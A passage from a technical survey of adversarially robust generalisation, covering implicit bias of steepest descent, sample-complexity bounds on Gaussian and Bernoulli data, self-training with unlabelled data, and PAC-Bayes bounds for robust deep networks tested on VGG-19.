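Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, worked out this preference for linear classifiers trained by steepest descent, a family of methods in which each step goes in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a step of given length. The methods differ in the norm, ℓr, that measures length. With the Euclidean norm, the method is ordinary gradient descent. With the ℓ1 norm, it is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient. They analysed an exponential loss under attack, with infinitely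 small steps and data that some linear classifier can separate robustly. They proved that the direction of w converges to that of the vector with the smallest ℓr norm among those whose worst-case margin is at least 1 on every training example.

Gradient descent controls the Euclidean norm, for which the √d appears under ℓ∞ attacks, and coordinate descent controls the ℓ1 norm. The way the weights are written also affects which norm training favours. If each weight is the difference of two squares and gradient descent adjusts the numbers being squared, the model can represent the same classifiers, but training favours a small ℓ1 norm. For this version, Tsilivis and colleagues proved convergence only to a point that meets the first-order conditions for a minimum.

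ℓ1 control is better against ℓ∞ attacks when W is held fixed, but the W needed to include a good classifier depends on the norm. A classifier with equal weights on all 3,072 CIFAR-10 inputs has an ℓ1 norm 55 times its Euclidean norm, so an ℓ1 limit large enough to include it reintroduces the √d factor.

Tsilivis and colleagues took this into account by assuming that a true weight vector labels all the data robustly, and using its norms as the limits. The table gives the order of their bounds for ℓ∞ attacks, multiplied by √n. "Sparse" means that only k of the d entries are non-zero, and that those k have size around 1.

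| True weights | Inputs | ℓ1 control | ℓ2 control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | d√(log d) + εd | d + εd |
| Sparse | Dense | k√(log d) + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) |
| Dense | Sparse | d√(log d) + εd | √(kd) + εd |
| Sparse | Sparse | k√(log d) + εk | k + ε√(kd) |

When both the weights and the inputs are sparse, the two bounds are nearly equal without an attack, but an ℓ∞ attack adds a term growing with √d only to the bound under ℓ2 control. When the true weights are dense and the inputs are sparse, ℓ2 control gives the better bound even against an ℓ∞ attack.

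Tsilivis and colleagues ran simulations with d = 512 and between 64 and 1,024 training examples, keeping ε small enough for a linear classifier to reach 100% robust training accuracy. With dense weights and inputs, all the methods had similar gaps in ordinary training, but in robust training with few examples, their robust gaps differed by more than 20 percentage points, with gradient descent doing worst. The data, the attack and the set of classifiers the model could represent were the same throughout, so this difference comes from the training method. The bounds do not fully explain it, since they predict similar results in the dense case. As ε approaches the largest value that still allows robust separation, the methods converge on the same classifier and the difference vanishes.

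The pattern does not fully carry over to neural networks. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 250 images of the digits 2 and 7, with ε = 0.2. Sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, achieved robust test accuracy about four points higher than gradient descent, although both reached 100% in training. On convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, gradient descent did better.

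### Experiments that change the input dimension

To test the effect of dimension, Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST digits at a time, using the exact worst-case attack, with images of 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels. To shrink an image, they replaced each block of four pixels with the square root of the sum of their squares. To enlarge one, they replaced each pixel with four pixels of half its value. Both operations preserve the Euclidean length of the image. The robust gap grew with the dimension. In a separate experiment, a stronger ℓ1 penalty on the weights reduced the gap, as the bounds suggest, although a smaller gap does not necessarily mean a lower test error.

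Chu ran a similar experiment in 2026 and got the opposite result. With 1,000 MNIST images and the same three dimensions, the gap between training and test accuracy was larger at d = 196 than at d = 3,136. But Chu used a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and single-step gradient attacks in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. A single gradient step finds the worst ℓ∞ perturbation for a two-class linear model, but it can miss the worst one for a network.

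The two experiments probably also differ in how they scale the images. In the enlarged images of Yin and colleagues, every pixel has half its old value while ε stays the same. Averaging a linear classifier's weights over the four copies of a pixel leaves every score unchanged and cannot increase ‖w‖₁, so the copies can be given equal weights. An attack of size ε on the enlarged image then lowers the margin as much as an attack of size 2ε on the original, so going from 784 to 3,136 pixels amounts to doubling the attack. The wider gap agrees with the bound, in which ε and √d appear only as a product, but it is not evidence that dimension matters separately from the strength of the attack.

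Chu mentions no adjustment to preserve length, and clips attacked pixels to the range from 0 to 1. The shrunken images of Yin and colleagues would not fit that range, because four white pixels become a single pixel of value 2. If Chu resized the images without preserving length, they are about four times as long at d = 3,136 as at d = 196, so a Euclidean attack with the same ε is about four times weaker relative to the image at the higher dimension. The single-step ℓ1 attack alters one pixel, which is a much smaller fraction of the larger image. Under both attacks, the wider gap at low dimension could simply reflect a relatively stronger attack.

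This explanation does not work for ℓ∞ attacks. Copying each pixel without halving its value leaves the worst-case margins available to a linear classifier unchanged, so the linear theory gives no reason to expect the gap to widen as the dimension rises or falls. The network may be responsible for the measured difference, since a small filter covers much more of a digit at 14 × 14 pixels than at 56 × 56. Chu's explanation is that the dimension enters only through a quantity of order n^(−1/d). With 1,000 images, and ignoring constants, this quantity is about 0.97 at d = 196 and 0.998 at d = 3,136, so it rises slightly while the measured gap falls.

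The two results are compatible. For linear classifiers, the gap grew when ε√d increased relative to the length of the image vector. In Chu's convolutional network, more pixels did not widen the gap. To separate the effect of dimension from the effects of scaling and architecture, someone would have to train both kinds of model on both kinds of resized image, with the same attack.

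## Gaussian data: a proven need for more samples

The √d in the linear bounds describes only the worst model in a class. The √d that Schmidt and colleagues found for data from two overlapping Gaussian clouds is a stronger result, because it applies to every learner.

### Learning from one example

In their Gaussian model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is x = yθ + noise. The learner does not know θ, the centre of the positive class. θ has length √d, so a typical coordinate has size about 1. The noise in each coordinate is an independent Gaussian with standard deviation σ of at most order d^(1/4), so in high dimension it can be far larger than the signal in that coordinate.

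A very simple learner takes a single example and uses w = y₁x₁ as its weights. These weights equal θ + g, where g is the noise in that example. On a fresh example with noise g′, the score multiplied by the true label is

(θ + g)·(θ + g′) = θ·θ + θ·g + θ·g′ + g·g′.

The first term is the signal and equals d. The two middle terms have a typical size of σ√d. The last term is a sum of d products of random sign, each of size about σ², so its typical size is σ²√d. If σ = c·d^(1/4), the last term has a typical size of c²d. For large d, the middle terms are then negligible and the signal is about 1/c² times the noise, regardless of the exact dimension. With c = ½, the signal is four standard deviations of the noise, and the classifier misclassifies about 0.003% of fresh examples. Most of each weight is noise, but the noise largely cancels over the d coordinates.

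### Why the adversary needs to face more examples

An ℓ∞ adversary subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin, and noise in the weights doesn't cancel in ‖w‖₁ because the norm sums absolute values. When noise of size σ dominates every weight, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8σd. The adversary then subtracts about 0.8σεd from a signal of d, so it defeats the classifier if 0.8σε is well above 1.

Averaging n samples, so that w = (1/n)·Σ yᵢxᵢ, shrinks the noise in each weight to σ/√n. The signal then exceeds the adversary's effect once n passes roughly 0.64ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d because σ² is of order √d.

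The table shows this for d = 100 million, σ = 100 (so c = 1) and ε = ¼, with every coordinate of θ equal to +1 or −1. For a linear classifier on Gaussian data, both errors can be calculated from the normal distribution.

| Examples averaged | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | about 100% |
| 4 | 2.3% | about 100% |
| 100 | about 0 | about 100% |
| 300 | about 0 | 99.8% |
| 600 | about 0 | 0.006% |

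With 100 examples, the same classifier withstands the attack on every training example. Each training example's noise is part of the weights, which raises that example's score by about 100d. The adversary can lower the score by only about 2d. The robust gap is therefore close to 100 percentage points and the standard gap close to 0. So the actual robust gap, and not just the bound on it, can be much larger than the standard gap.

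Schmidt and colleagues proved a general guarantee for averaging. If σ is at most d^(1/4)/32, the robust error is at most 1% with high probability once

- n ≥ 1, for ε up to ¼·d^(−1/4);
- n ≥ 64ε²√d, for ε between ¼·d^(−1/4) and ¼.

Very small attacks therefore require no extra examples. Above that threshold, the number of examples needed for the guarantee is quadratic in ε, so doubling the attack radius quadruples it.

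### A lower bound for every learner

To rule out the possibility that averaging is just a poor method, Schmidt and colleagues studied how much one can learn about θ from n examples. They drew each coordinate of θ from a standard Gaussian. Given the training examples, θ has a Gaussian distribution centred on a vector m, which is the sample average shrunk towards zero. Given the same data, a new positive example has a Gaussian distribution centred on m, and a new negative example has one of the same shape centred on −m.

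Now let the adversary subtract m from every positive example and add m to every negative one. Both classes end up with the same distribution around zero, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average. The adversary may do this as long as no coordinate of m exceeds ε. A typical coordinate of m is about √n/σ in size, and the largest of the d coordinates is about √(2 ln d) times as large. That is where the logarithm in the result comes from:

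if n ≤ ε²σ²/(8 ln d), the expected robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/d).

The argument makes no assumption about the type of classifier, the training method or the computing power. When σ² is of order √d, the √d factor therefore cannot come from a loose analysis of one method. The adversary in the proof is also weak, since it uses one fixed perturbation per class, which it can calculate from the training data without knowing θ or the classifier. The same proof covers a shift in the class means between training and testing.

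*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives bounds for noise of exactly σ = d^(1/4), as in the table. One example is enough for a standard error of at most 1/3. If ε²√d is large enough, 4ε²√d examples are enough for a robust error of at most 0.1%, while ε²√d/(8 ln d) examples are too few for any learner to do meaningfully better than chance. For d = 100 million and ε = ¼, these two sample sizes are 2,500 and 4.2. With four examples, averaging has a standard error of 2.3%, but every learner has an expected robust error of practically 50% or more.

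A learner can avoid a large gap by always answering "positive", but a learner that classifies its four training examples robustly must have an expected robust gap of at least about 50 points.

The bounds establish the growth with √d, up to a logarithm, much more precisely than the number of examples needed. The two numbers in the example differ by a factor of almost 600, and the table shows averaging becoming robust somewhere between them. At ε = ¼, the lower bound stays below one example until d is about 3.8 million. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar note in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) that Bhagoji and colleagues slightly improved the bound in 2019.

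Standard learning is unusually easy on Gaussian data of this kind, so the √d factor is compatible with Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof that robustness does not increase the number of samples needed in the distribution-free setting.

### Binary data and thresholding

In the second model of Schmidt and colleagues, the Bernoulli model, every coordinate of x and θ is +1 or −1. Each coordinate of x agrees with yθ with probability ½ + τ, where τ is of order d^(−1/4). When d is 100 million, a τ of 0.0123 is enough to learn from one example with a standard error of at most 1%, even though each coordinate agrees only 51.2% of the time.

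Schmidt and colleagues proved that the robust error of linear classifiers also stays near ½ unless n is at least of order ε²d/ln d. At fixed ε, this bound grows faster with d than the Gaussian one, but linear classifiers can resist only attacks of about the size of τ in this model. With ε of order d^(−1/4), the bound is again of order √d up to the logarithm. When ε exceeds 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, even with unlimited data.

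In the lecture notes *Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Mądry, Lala and colleagues (2018) explain the √d intuitively. A robust linear classifier has to get the signs of θ right, and learning one sign is like telling a slightly biased coin from a fair one. With a bias of τ, that takes on the order of 1/τ² tosses, which is √d here.

Thresholding, which rounds each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1, removes the need for extra samples for any ε below 1. No similar step can remove it in the Gaussian model, because the lower bound there also covers non-linear classifiers. Standard sample complexity therefore poorly predicts robust sample complexity, since the two models are about equally easy for standard learning.

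### Experiments with smaller training sets

Schmidt and colleagues looked for the same pattern in images. They trained convolutional networks on nested subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and tested the networks with a 20-step gradient attack. SVHN was especially useful because it has more than 600,000 training images. For each subset and attack strength, they recorded the best test accuracy across several training radii and, on SVHN, across two network sizes.

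On all three datasets, the networks needed considerably more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than on clean images. Part of this gap may be unrelated to sample size, because the best achievable robust accuracy may be lower than the best achievable standard accuracy, which would make the same target harder to reach under attack. The SVHN curves are better evidence because each can be judged by where it levels off rather than by a shared target. As images were added, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

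With the full training sets, robust accuracy on MNIST was around 90% and differed little between training and testing. The CIFAR-10 network reached 87% accuracy on clean test images but only 47% robust test accuracy.

The Bernoulli model may explain the results on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of their MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer, and the network then needed significantly fewer images for robust accuracy. At ε = 0.1, it was nearly as robust as the best networks known at the time, even without adversarial training. The original network could have learned the same filters, so fixing the layer only restricted what the network could learn. Thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values.

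### Unlabelled examples

Several groups showed in 2019 that most of the extra examples in the Gaussian model do not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, start from a simple inequality:

rob(f) ≤ P(f changes its answer somewhere in U(x)) + err(f).

A classifier that fails under attack either misclassifies x itself or changes its answer within the perturbation set. Checking for such a change doesn't require the correct label, so only estimating the standard error requires labelled data.

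Their method for the Gaussian model finds the direction in which the unlabelled points vary most, which is close to the line through θ and −θ. One labelled example then shows which end is positive. This takes on the order of d unlabelled points, more than the √d needed when learning from labelled points.

Carmon and colleagues reduced this to order √d with self-training. They use the few labelled examples to build a rough classifier, let it label the unlabelled points, and average those points with their guessed labels. If the rough classifier is right 84% of the time, the wrong labels shrink the θ part of the average to about 68% of its size but hardly change its direction. The noise keeps shrinking as the sample grows, so the average still ends up pointing along θ. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar result that matches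 the labelled sample size of Schmidt and colleagues up to a constant factor.

In the worked example, the guarantee for self-training requires one labelled example and 180,000 unlabelled ones, while the guarantee for averaging requires 2,500 labelled examples. Self-training's guarantee therefore requires fewer labels but more examples in total. The lower bound still applies to this total, because a learner with n labelled examples can ignore some of the labels. If a mixed sample smaller than the bound were enough, a fully labelled sample of the same size would be enough too, which would contradict the bound.

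Irrelevant data increase the number of samples needed. Carmon and colleagues analysed a case in which only some of the unlabelled points come from the two classes and the rest are pure noise. If half are relevant, self-training needs twice as many relevant points as it would without the noise, and so four times as many points altogether.

They also tested the idea on SVHN, using adversarial training and attacks of size 4/255:

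| Training data | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled images | 75.3% | 94.7% |
| The same, plus 531,000 unlabelled images | 86.0% | 97.1% |
| All 604,000 images labelled | 86.4% | 97.5% |

On SVHN, the extra images raised robust accuracy by 10.7 points without their labels and by 11.1 points with them. On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled photographs gave a robust accuracy of 62.5% at ε = 8/255, compared with 55.4% for a similar method that used only the labelled images. With those photographs, 8,000 labels were enough to beat networks trained on all 50,000 labelled images alone. The CIFAR-10 result overstates the saving in labels, because Carmon and colleagues selected the photographs with a classifier trained to recognise the CIFAR-10 classes. The SVHN comparison does not have this problem.

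### More data and the difference in clean loss

More data can also widen the "cross generalization gap" of Chen and colleagues, the difference in clean test loss between robust and ordinary models.

The effect comes from how ordinary and adversarial training set the weights when the loss is linear and the size of every weight is limited. For each coordinate, ordinary training averages y·x over the sample and gives the weight its maximum size, with the sign of that average. Adversarial training does the same if the average is larger than ε in absolute value. Otherwise it sets the weight to zero, because an attack on that coordinate would raise the loss by more than the coordinate lowers it.

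As data accumulate, the averages converge to the true mean, which is μ in every coordinate. If ε is larger than μ, adversarial training eventually discards every coordinate while ordinary training learns to use them all, so the gap widens permanently. If ε is smaller than μ, the gap widens only temporarily, but for longer when ε is close to μ. With σ = 2μ, it widens until there are at least 18 examples for ε = 0.9μ and at least 36 for ε = 0.99μ.

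The permanent widening is less alarming than it sounds. When ε exceeds μ, the adversary can cancel the class means, so no classifier can have a robust error below ½ with any amount of data. Schmidt and colleagues study smaller attacks, for which a robust classifier exists but is hard to find. A wider gap in linear loss also need not mean a wider gap in error rates. Halving every weight of a useful classifier halves its average score and so worsens its loss, but changes none of its predictions.

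### From Gaussian data to images

Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly, but their theorem does not prove this. It averages over all directions of θ, so it shows that no learner can do well on most of them. A learner that has prior information about the right θ may need fewer examples, and Schmidt and colleagues point out that the structure of a convolutional network provides some. They also accept that real images may have much less noise than the model assumes.

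If pixels play the role of the model's coordinates, CIFAR-10 images also probably have too few dimensions for the Gaussian theorem to explain the large robust gap on that dataset. Carmon and colleagues extended the model to tasks in which standard learning needs n₀ examples instead of one. Robust learning then needs on the order of ε²√(d·n₀) examples, up to a logarithm, where ε is relative to the typical size of a coordinate of θ and is assumed to be below ½. This is much larger than n₀ only if d is much larger than n₀/ε⁴. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so n₀ would have to be far below 192 even at ε = ½, and far below 12 at ε = ¼. It seems doubtful that ordinary learning on CIFAR-10 needs so few images. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem that more images help.

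Later work has broadened the theory without settling this. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) proves a similar difference in sample size for a more general family of Gaussian models. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies models that learn a new task from examples in the prompt, without changing their weights. Standard prediction needs only one example, while robust prediction needs on the order of √d. Kumano compares standard error with the best achievable standard error, and robust error with the best achievable robust error, which avoids the problem of a common accuracy target. The attack is Euclidean and shorter than the class mean, so the √d is not limited to ℓ∞ attacks. But the theory covers only transformers with linear attention, a simplified form, and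 Gaussian tasks that are rotated versions of one another.

*Robust Alignment* also uses the Gaussian model to justify a training method for real images, which encourages consistent predictions on altered copies of an image. The paper's theorem says that a gap in generalisation error grows as √d/log d and that about √d unlabelled points can close it. An error rate cannot grow without limit, so the growing quantity must be a number of examples. The theorem also treats the unlabelled points as fresh draws from the distribution, whereas methods of this kind usually make them by altering the training images. An altered copy of a training image carries much less new information about θ than a new image does, so the theorem gives the method little support, and the case for it has to rest on the experimental results.

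## Deep networks, PAC-Bayes bounds: the gradient factor that was removed

On Gaussian data, a lower bound shows that every learner needs more examples to be robust. The extra factor in a 2018 PAC-Bayes bound for robust deep networks had no lower bound to support it and could become infinite. In 2023 Xiao and colleagues removed it with a short argument. They also concluded that such terms do not contribute to the poor robust generalisation of trained networks, but their argument does not prove this.

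### Adding noise to the weights

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a network whose weights carry random noise. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, used one to derive a bound for the network without noise. Their network has L layers of width at most h and ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. Each input vector has Euclidean norm at most B. The matrix W_i holds the weights of layer i. Its spectral norm ‖W_i‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and its Frobenius norm ‖W_i‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

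Suppose we add a noise matrix V_i to each W_i, with ‖V_i‖ at most ‖W_i‖/L. The network's list of class scores then moves by a distance of at most

e · B · (product of all ‖W_i‖) · (sum of all ‖V_i‖/‖W_i‖),

where e is about 2.718. The proof follows the error through the network. Each layer stretches the incoming error by at most (1 + 1/L)‖W_i‖ and adds a new error of at most ‖V_i‖ times the length of its input. Over L layers, the factors of 1 + 1/L multiply to at most e.

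With several classes, the margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. If the noise moves every score by less than γ/4, it moves the difference between any two scores by less than γ/2. An example with a margin above γ therefore keeps a margin above γ/2 after the noise. Conversely, if the margin is above γ/2 after the noise, the original network classifies the example correctly. If the noise is this mild at least half the time, then with probability at least 1 − δ

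err(f) ≤ err_n,γ(f) + 4√( (KL + ln(6n/δ)) / (n − 1) ),

where err_n,γ(f) is the share of training examples with a margin of γ or less.

The starting distribution P is a Gaussian centred on zero, with the same standard deviation σ as the noise. KL is then at most the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ², so more noise gives a better bound. Neyshabur and colleagues use about as much noise as their limit on the scores allows, and obtain

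err(f) − err_n,γ(f) ≤ order of √( (B²L²h·ln(Lh)·Φ + ln(Ln/δ)) / (γ²n) ).

### Spectral complexity

The quantity Φ is the spectral complexity of the network:

Φ = (product of all ‖W_i‖²) · (sum of all ‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖²).

The product of the spectral norms limits how much the network can magnify the distance between two inputs. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes the squared product as a measure of how sensitive the output is to the input, and the margin as a measure of confidence. Each ratio in the sum is 1 if the layer responds to only one direction, and can reach h if the layer stretches every direction equally. So Φ is large when the layers can stretch their inputs a lot and in many directions.

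For ten layers of width 100 that stretch all directions equally, Φ is 1,000 if every spectral norm is 1 and about a billion if every norm is 2. Because the bound contains √Φ, it is 1,024 times larger in the second case. The product of the spectral norms can greatly overstate the network's real magnification, because the direction that one layer stretches most may not be the one that the next layer stretches most.

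Multiplying the last layer by 10 multiplies both √Φ and every margin by 10 without changing any prediction, so only the ratio √Φ/γ is meaningful when comparing networks.

Neyshabur and colleagues also compared their bound with a VC-dimension bound of order √(L²h²/n), up to logarithms. Even with the most favourable norms and margins, theirs is smaller only if ‖W_i‖_F is well below √(h/L)·‖W_i‖, which requires layers whose weights are concentrated in relatively few directions. They do not expect an improvement for unstructured random weights.

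### The worst input moves with the weights

In the robust case, the noise changes both the network and the input that the adversary chooses. A direct extension of the proof has to compare two networks at two different inputs, which can be far apart even when the weights are nearly equal.

A network with one input and two classes is enough to show this. Let x = 0 and ε = 1, so the adversary can choose any x′ between −1 and 1. The correct class scores (5 + w)x′ and the other class scores 5x′, so the margin is wx′.

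| w | Worst x′ | Score of the correct class | Score of the other class | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1 | −5.01 | −5 | −0.01 |
| −0.01 | 1 | 4.99 | 5 | −0.01 |

Changing w by 0.02 moves the worst input from one end of the interval to the other and changes both scores by about 10, but the worst-case margin stays the same.

### A minimum size for the gradient

*Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (Farnia, Zhang and Tse, 2018) uses an extra assumption to control the movement of the input. It analyses specific attacks instead of the true worst case. The simplest is the fast gradient method, which moves the input a distance ε in the direction that raises the loss fastest, given by the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, divided by its length. When the gradient is very short, a tiny change can reverse its direction, as in the example above.

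They therefore assumed that the gradient is never shorter than some κ > 0. This must hold for every network in the class, every label and every input within ε of the possible data. Under this assumption, the perturbations for two networks differ by at most 2ε/κ times the difference between their gradients. The resulting bound has B + ε in place of B, and Φ(1 + C)² in place of Φ, where

C = (ε/κ) · (product of all ‖W_i‖) · (‖W_1‖ + ‖W_1‖‖W_2‖ + … + ‖W_1‖‖W_2‖⋯‖W_L‖).

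For ten layers, each with spectral norm 1, C is 10ε/κ. If each has spectral norm 2, C is about 2.1 million times ε/κ. As κ approaches 0, C and the bound grow without limit. The original bound has (1 + C)² under a square root, so its main term is proportional to 1 + C. Xiao and colleagues omit the square when they restate the bound, but Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) keep it in *S2O*.

When ε = 0, the factor C disappears and the bound reduces to the standard one, apart from a logarithmic term. The bound therefore passes the test of setting ε to 0, even though C turned out to be unnecessary.

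The assumption is also hard to satisfy. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient shrinks towards zero as a network becomes confident in the correct label, so successful training tends to push κ down. Farnia and colleagues trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with a cap on its spectral norms, and took the gradient lengths they measured afterwards as support for the assumption. But they measured only at the training images, while the theorem needs the minimum over all points within ε of the data. The theorem also requires smooth activations, which excludes ReLU.

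For an attack with several gradient steps, the bound contains a geometric series with one term per step. If each term is twice the previous one, fifteen steps make the extra term 32,767 times as large as it is for a single step of the same size. The third attack replaces the limit ε with a penalty on distance and needs a separate smoothness assumption.

### The worst-input inequality

In the example with two scores, the worst-case margin stayed the same even though the worst input moved, which suggests a way round the problem. Xiao and colleagues proved that worst-case margins are stable in general.

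Let g and g′ be two functions on the same perturbation set, such as a network's margin before and after the noise. Let a be the input that minimises g and b the input that minimises g′. The adversary minimises the margin, so the worst-case values are g(a) and g′(b). Suppose g(a) is at least as large as g′(b).

1. Because a is the minimum of g, g(a) ≤ g(b).
2. Subtracting g′(b) from both sides gives g(a) − g′(b) ≤ g(b) − g′(b).
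3. The left side is the difference between the two worst-case values, and the right side is the difference between the two functions at the single input b.

If g′(b) is the larger value, the same steps give g′(b) − g(a) ≤ g′(a) − g(a), which compares the two functions at a. The worst-case values therefore differ by at most the difference between the functions at either a or b. The distance between a and b does not matter, and the proof needs no gradient.

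The inequality applies to single numbers, so it cannot control the whole list of scores. Xiao and colleagues therefore rewrote the PAC-Bayes argument in terms of the difference between the scores of two classes. At any fixed input, noise changes this difference by at most twice the earlier limit on the scores. After a Euclidean attack, the input is no longer than B + ε. By the inequality, the worst-case difference between the two scores changes by at most

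2e · (B + ε) · (product of all ‖W_i‖) · (sum of all ‖V_i‖/‖W_i‖).

The rest of the standard proof then works as before, with noise smaller by a factor of B/(B + ε). The result is

rob(f) − rob_n,γ(f) ≤ order of √( ((B + ε)²L²h·ln(Lh)·Φ + ln(Ln/δ)) / (γ²n) ),

where rob_n,γ(f) is the share of training examples whose worst-case margin is γ or less. The bound covers the true worst case, allows ReLU and contains no κ.

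The same argument works for other perturbation sets if D, the length of the longest input the adversary can use, replaces B + ε. The bound therefore hardly depends on the adversary's strength. If the adversary could replace any image with any other image of length at most B, D would equal B, and the robust bound would be identical to the standard one for the same Φ and γ. No classifier could do anything useful against such an adversary, but the failure would already appear in the training error.

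Xiao and colleagues also extended the bound to a simplified residual network, in which each layer adds its input to its output. To do this, they replaced ‖W_i‖ with ‖W_i‖ + 1 in the relevant places. Jin and colleagues started from the matched bound and dropped the assumption that the noise is independent across weights. They therefore penalised correlations between weights during training, which improved robustness in their experiments.

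### The bounds on VGG-19

Xiao and colleagues evaluated the bounds on VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network. They used both standard and adversarial training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a harder, 100-class version of CIFAR-10. The two ratio rows were calculated from their figures.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gap | 1.13% | 9.21% | 23.61% |
| Robust gap | 9.67% | 51.41% | 78.82% |
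| Robust gap ÷ standard gap | 8.6 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Standard bound (Neyshabur and colleagues) | 1.33 × 10⁴ | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 3.41 × 10¹¹ |
| Robust bound (Farnia and colleagues) | not available | not available | not available |
| Robust bound (Xiao and colleagues) | 3.23 × 10⁴ | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ | 1.66 × 10¹³ |
| Robust bound ÷ standard bound | 2.4 | 45 | 49 |

On each dataset, the bound and the gap are both larger in the robust case than in the standard case. Both bounds also rank the datasets correctly by gap. But from MNIST to CIFAR-100, the robust gap grows about eightfold, while the robust bound grows about 500 million-fold. The ratio of the robust gap to the standard gap falls from 8.6 to 3.3, while the ratio of the robust bound to the standard bound rises from 2.4 to 49.

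The gap ratio falls partly because a gap cannot exceed 100%, so with a standard gap of 23.61% the ratio cannot exceed about 4.2. Subtracting the gaps instead of dividing them gives differences of 8.5, 42.2 and 55.2 percentage points, which rise with the bound ratio. Three datasets are too few to settle which comparison is more informative.

The bounds also rank the gaps incorrectly across datasets. The robust gap on CIFAR-10 is more than twice the standard gap on CIFAR-100, but its bound is almost six times smaller. The robust gap on MNIST is slightly larger than the standard gap on CIFAR-10, but its bound is about 41,000 times smaller.

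### Whether the removed term could still matter

Xiao and colleagues concluded from their proof that the mismatch terms exist solely because of mathematical issues. This is right for the gradient factor, because the new bound is finite even when the gradient can vanish. The infinity in the 2018 bound therefore came from its proof. With fixed norms and margins, the new bound on the robust gap shrinks as 1/√n whatever the gradients are.

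They also concluded that the mismatch terms do not contribute to poor robust generalisation. This does not follow, because the matched bound is far too large to constrain the gap of these networks. The bound would still hold if the true gap rose from 5% to 90% as the gradients became smaller. With the same norms and margins, the CIFAR-10 bound would fall below 1 only with about 2 × 10²⁶ training images, and the dataset has 50,000. A vacuous bound can still contain the right factors, but showing that it does requires separate evidence.

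Matching bounds also do not imply similar gaps. In the Gaussian example, the classifier formed by averaging 100 training examples had a standard gap near 0 and a robust gap near 100 percentage points. Φ is the same in both bounds because the classifier is the same. The inputs have a length of about one million, and the attack adds at most 2,500 to that. The typical training margin falls by about 2% under attack. With γ set to those margins, the robust bound is only about 2% larger than the standard one. A valid robust bound must be close to 1 or higher here, so the standard bound must be too, even though the standard gap is almost zero.

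The proof therefore removes one candidate explanation's support in theory, but it does not identify what causes the gap.

### Larger norms after adversarial training

Xiao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads to weights with a larger Φ and to smaller margins. In their CIFAR-10 result, these two changes must account for nearly all of the 45-fold difference between the bounds, because the attack makes the images only slightly longer. √Φ/γ must therefore be roughly 40 times larger in the adversarially trained network. If the whole difference came from the spectral norms, each of the 19 layers would need to stretch its input only about 22% more.

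Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, examined 88 VGG models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They multiplied the layers' Frobenius norms and divided by the margin, using attacked examples to measure the margin of adversarially trained models. They set the margin at the 5th percentile of the training examples. The result was consistently larger after adversarial training. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, they also measured both gaps under both kinds of training:

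| Training | Standard gap | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.45% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 26.34% | 58.90% |

The robust gap after ordinary training was 0% because that network failed on every attacked image in both the training and test sets. The standard gaps are more informative. Both networks fitted the clean training images perfectly, but the adversarially trained one had larger norms and a standard gap 16 points wider. This is consistent with the norm explanation, although adversarial training changes much else about a network.

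The difference between the adversarially trained network's two gaps is harder to explain this way. Both gaps are for the same weights, so Φ is identical, yet the robust gap is 33 points larger. Xiao, Fan and colleagues attribute this difference to the part of their bound that grows with ε and does not depend on the trained weights. But ε increases the relevant length only slightly. Smaller margins under attack might account for more of the difference, but their analysis uses the same norm-to-margin ratio for both gaps, so it cannot show this.

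A more direct test is to reduce the norms and see whether the gap shrinks. Farnia and colleagues capped the spectral norm of every layer, choosing the cap on 500 validation images. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results. Accuracy is on clean images for ordinary training, and on images perturbed by the training attack for adversarial training. The attack used 15 gradient steps.

| Network and attack | Training / test accuracy, no cap | Training / test accuracy, cap | Gap in points, no cap → cap |
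|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, none | 100% / 79% | 100% / 79% | 21 → 21 |
| AlexNet, Euclidean | 99% / 50% | 92% / 62% | 49 → 30 |
| AlexNet, ℓ∞ | 99% / 44% | 86% / 54% | 55 → 32 |
| ResNet, Euclidean | 99% / 49% | 100% / 55% | 50 → 45 |
| ResNet, ℓ∞ | 98% / 44% | 72% / 53% | 54 → 19 |

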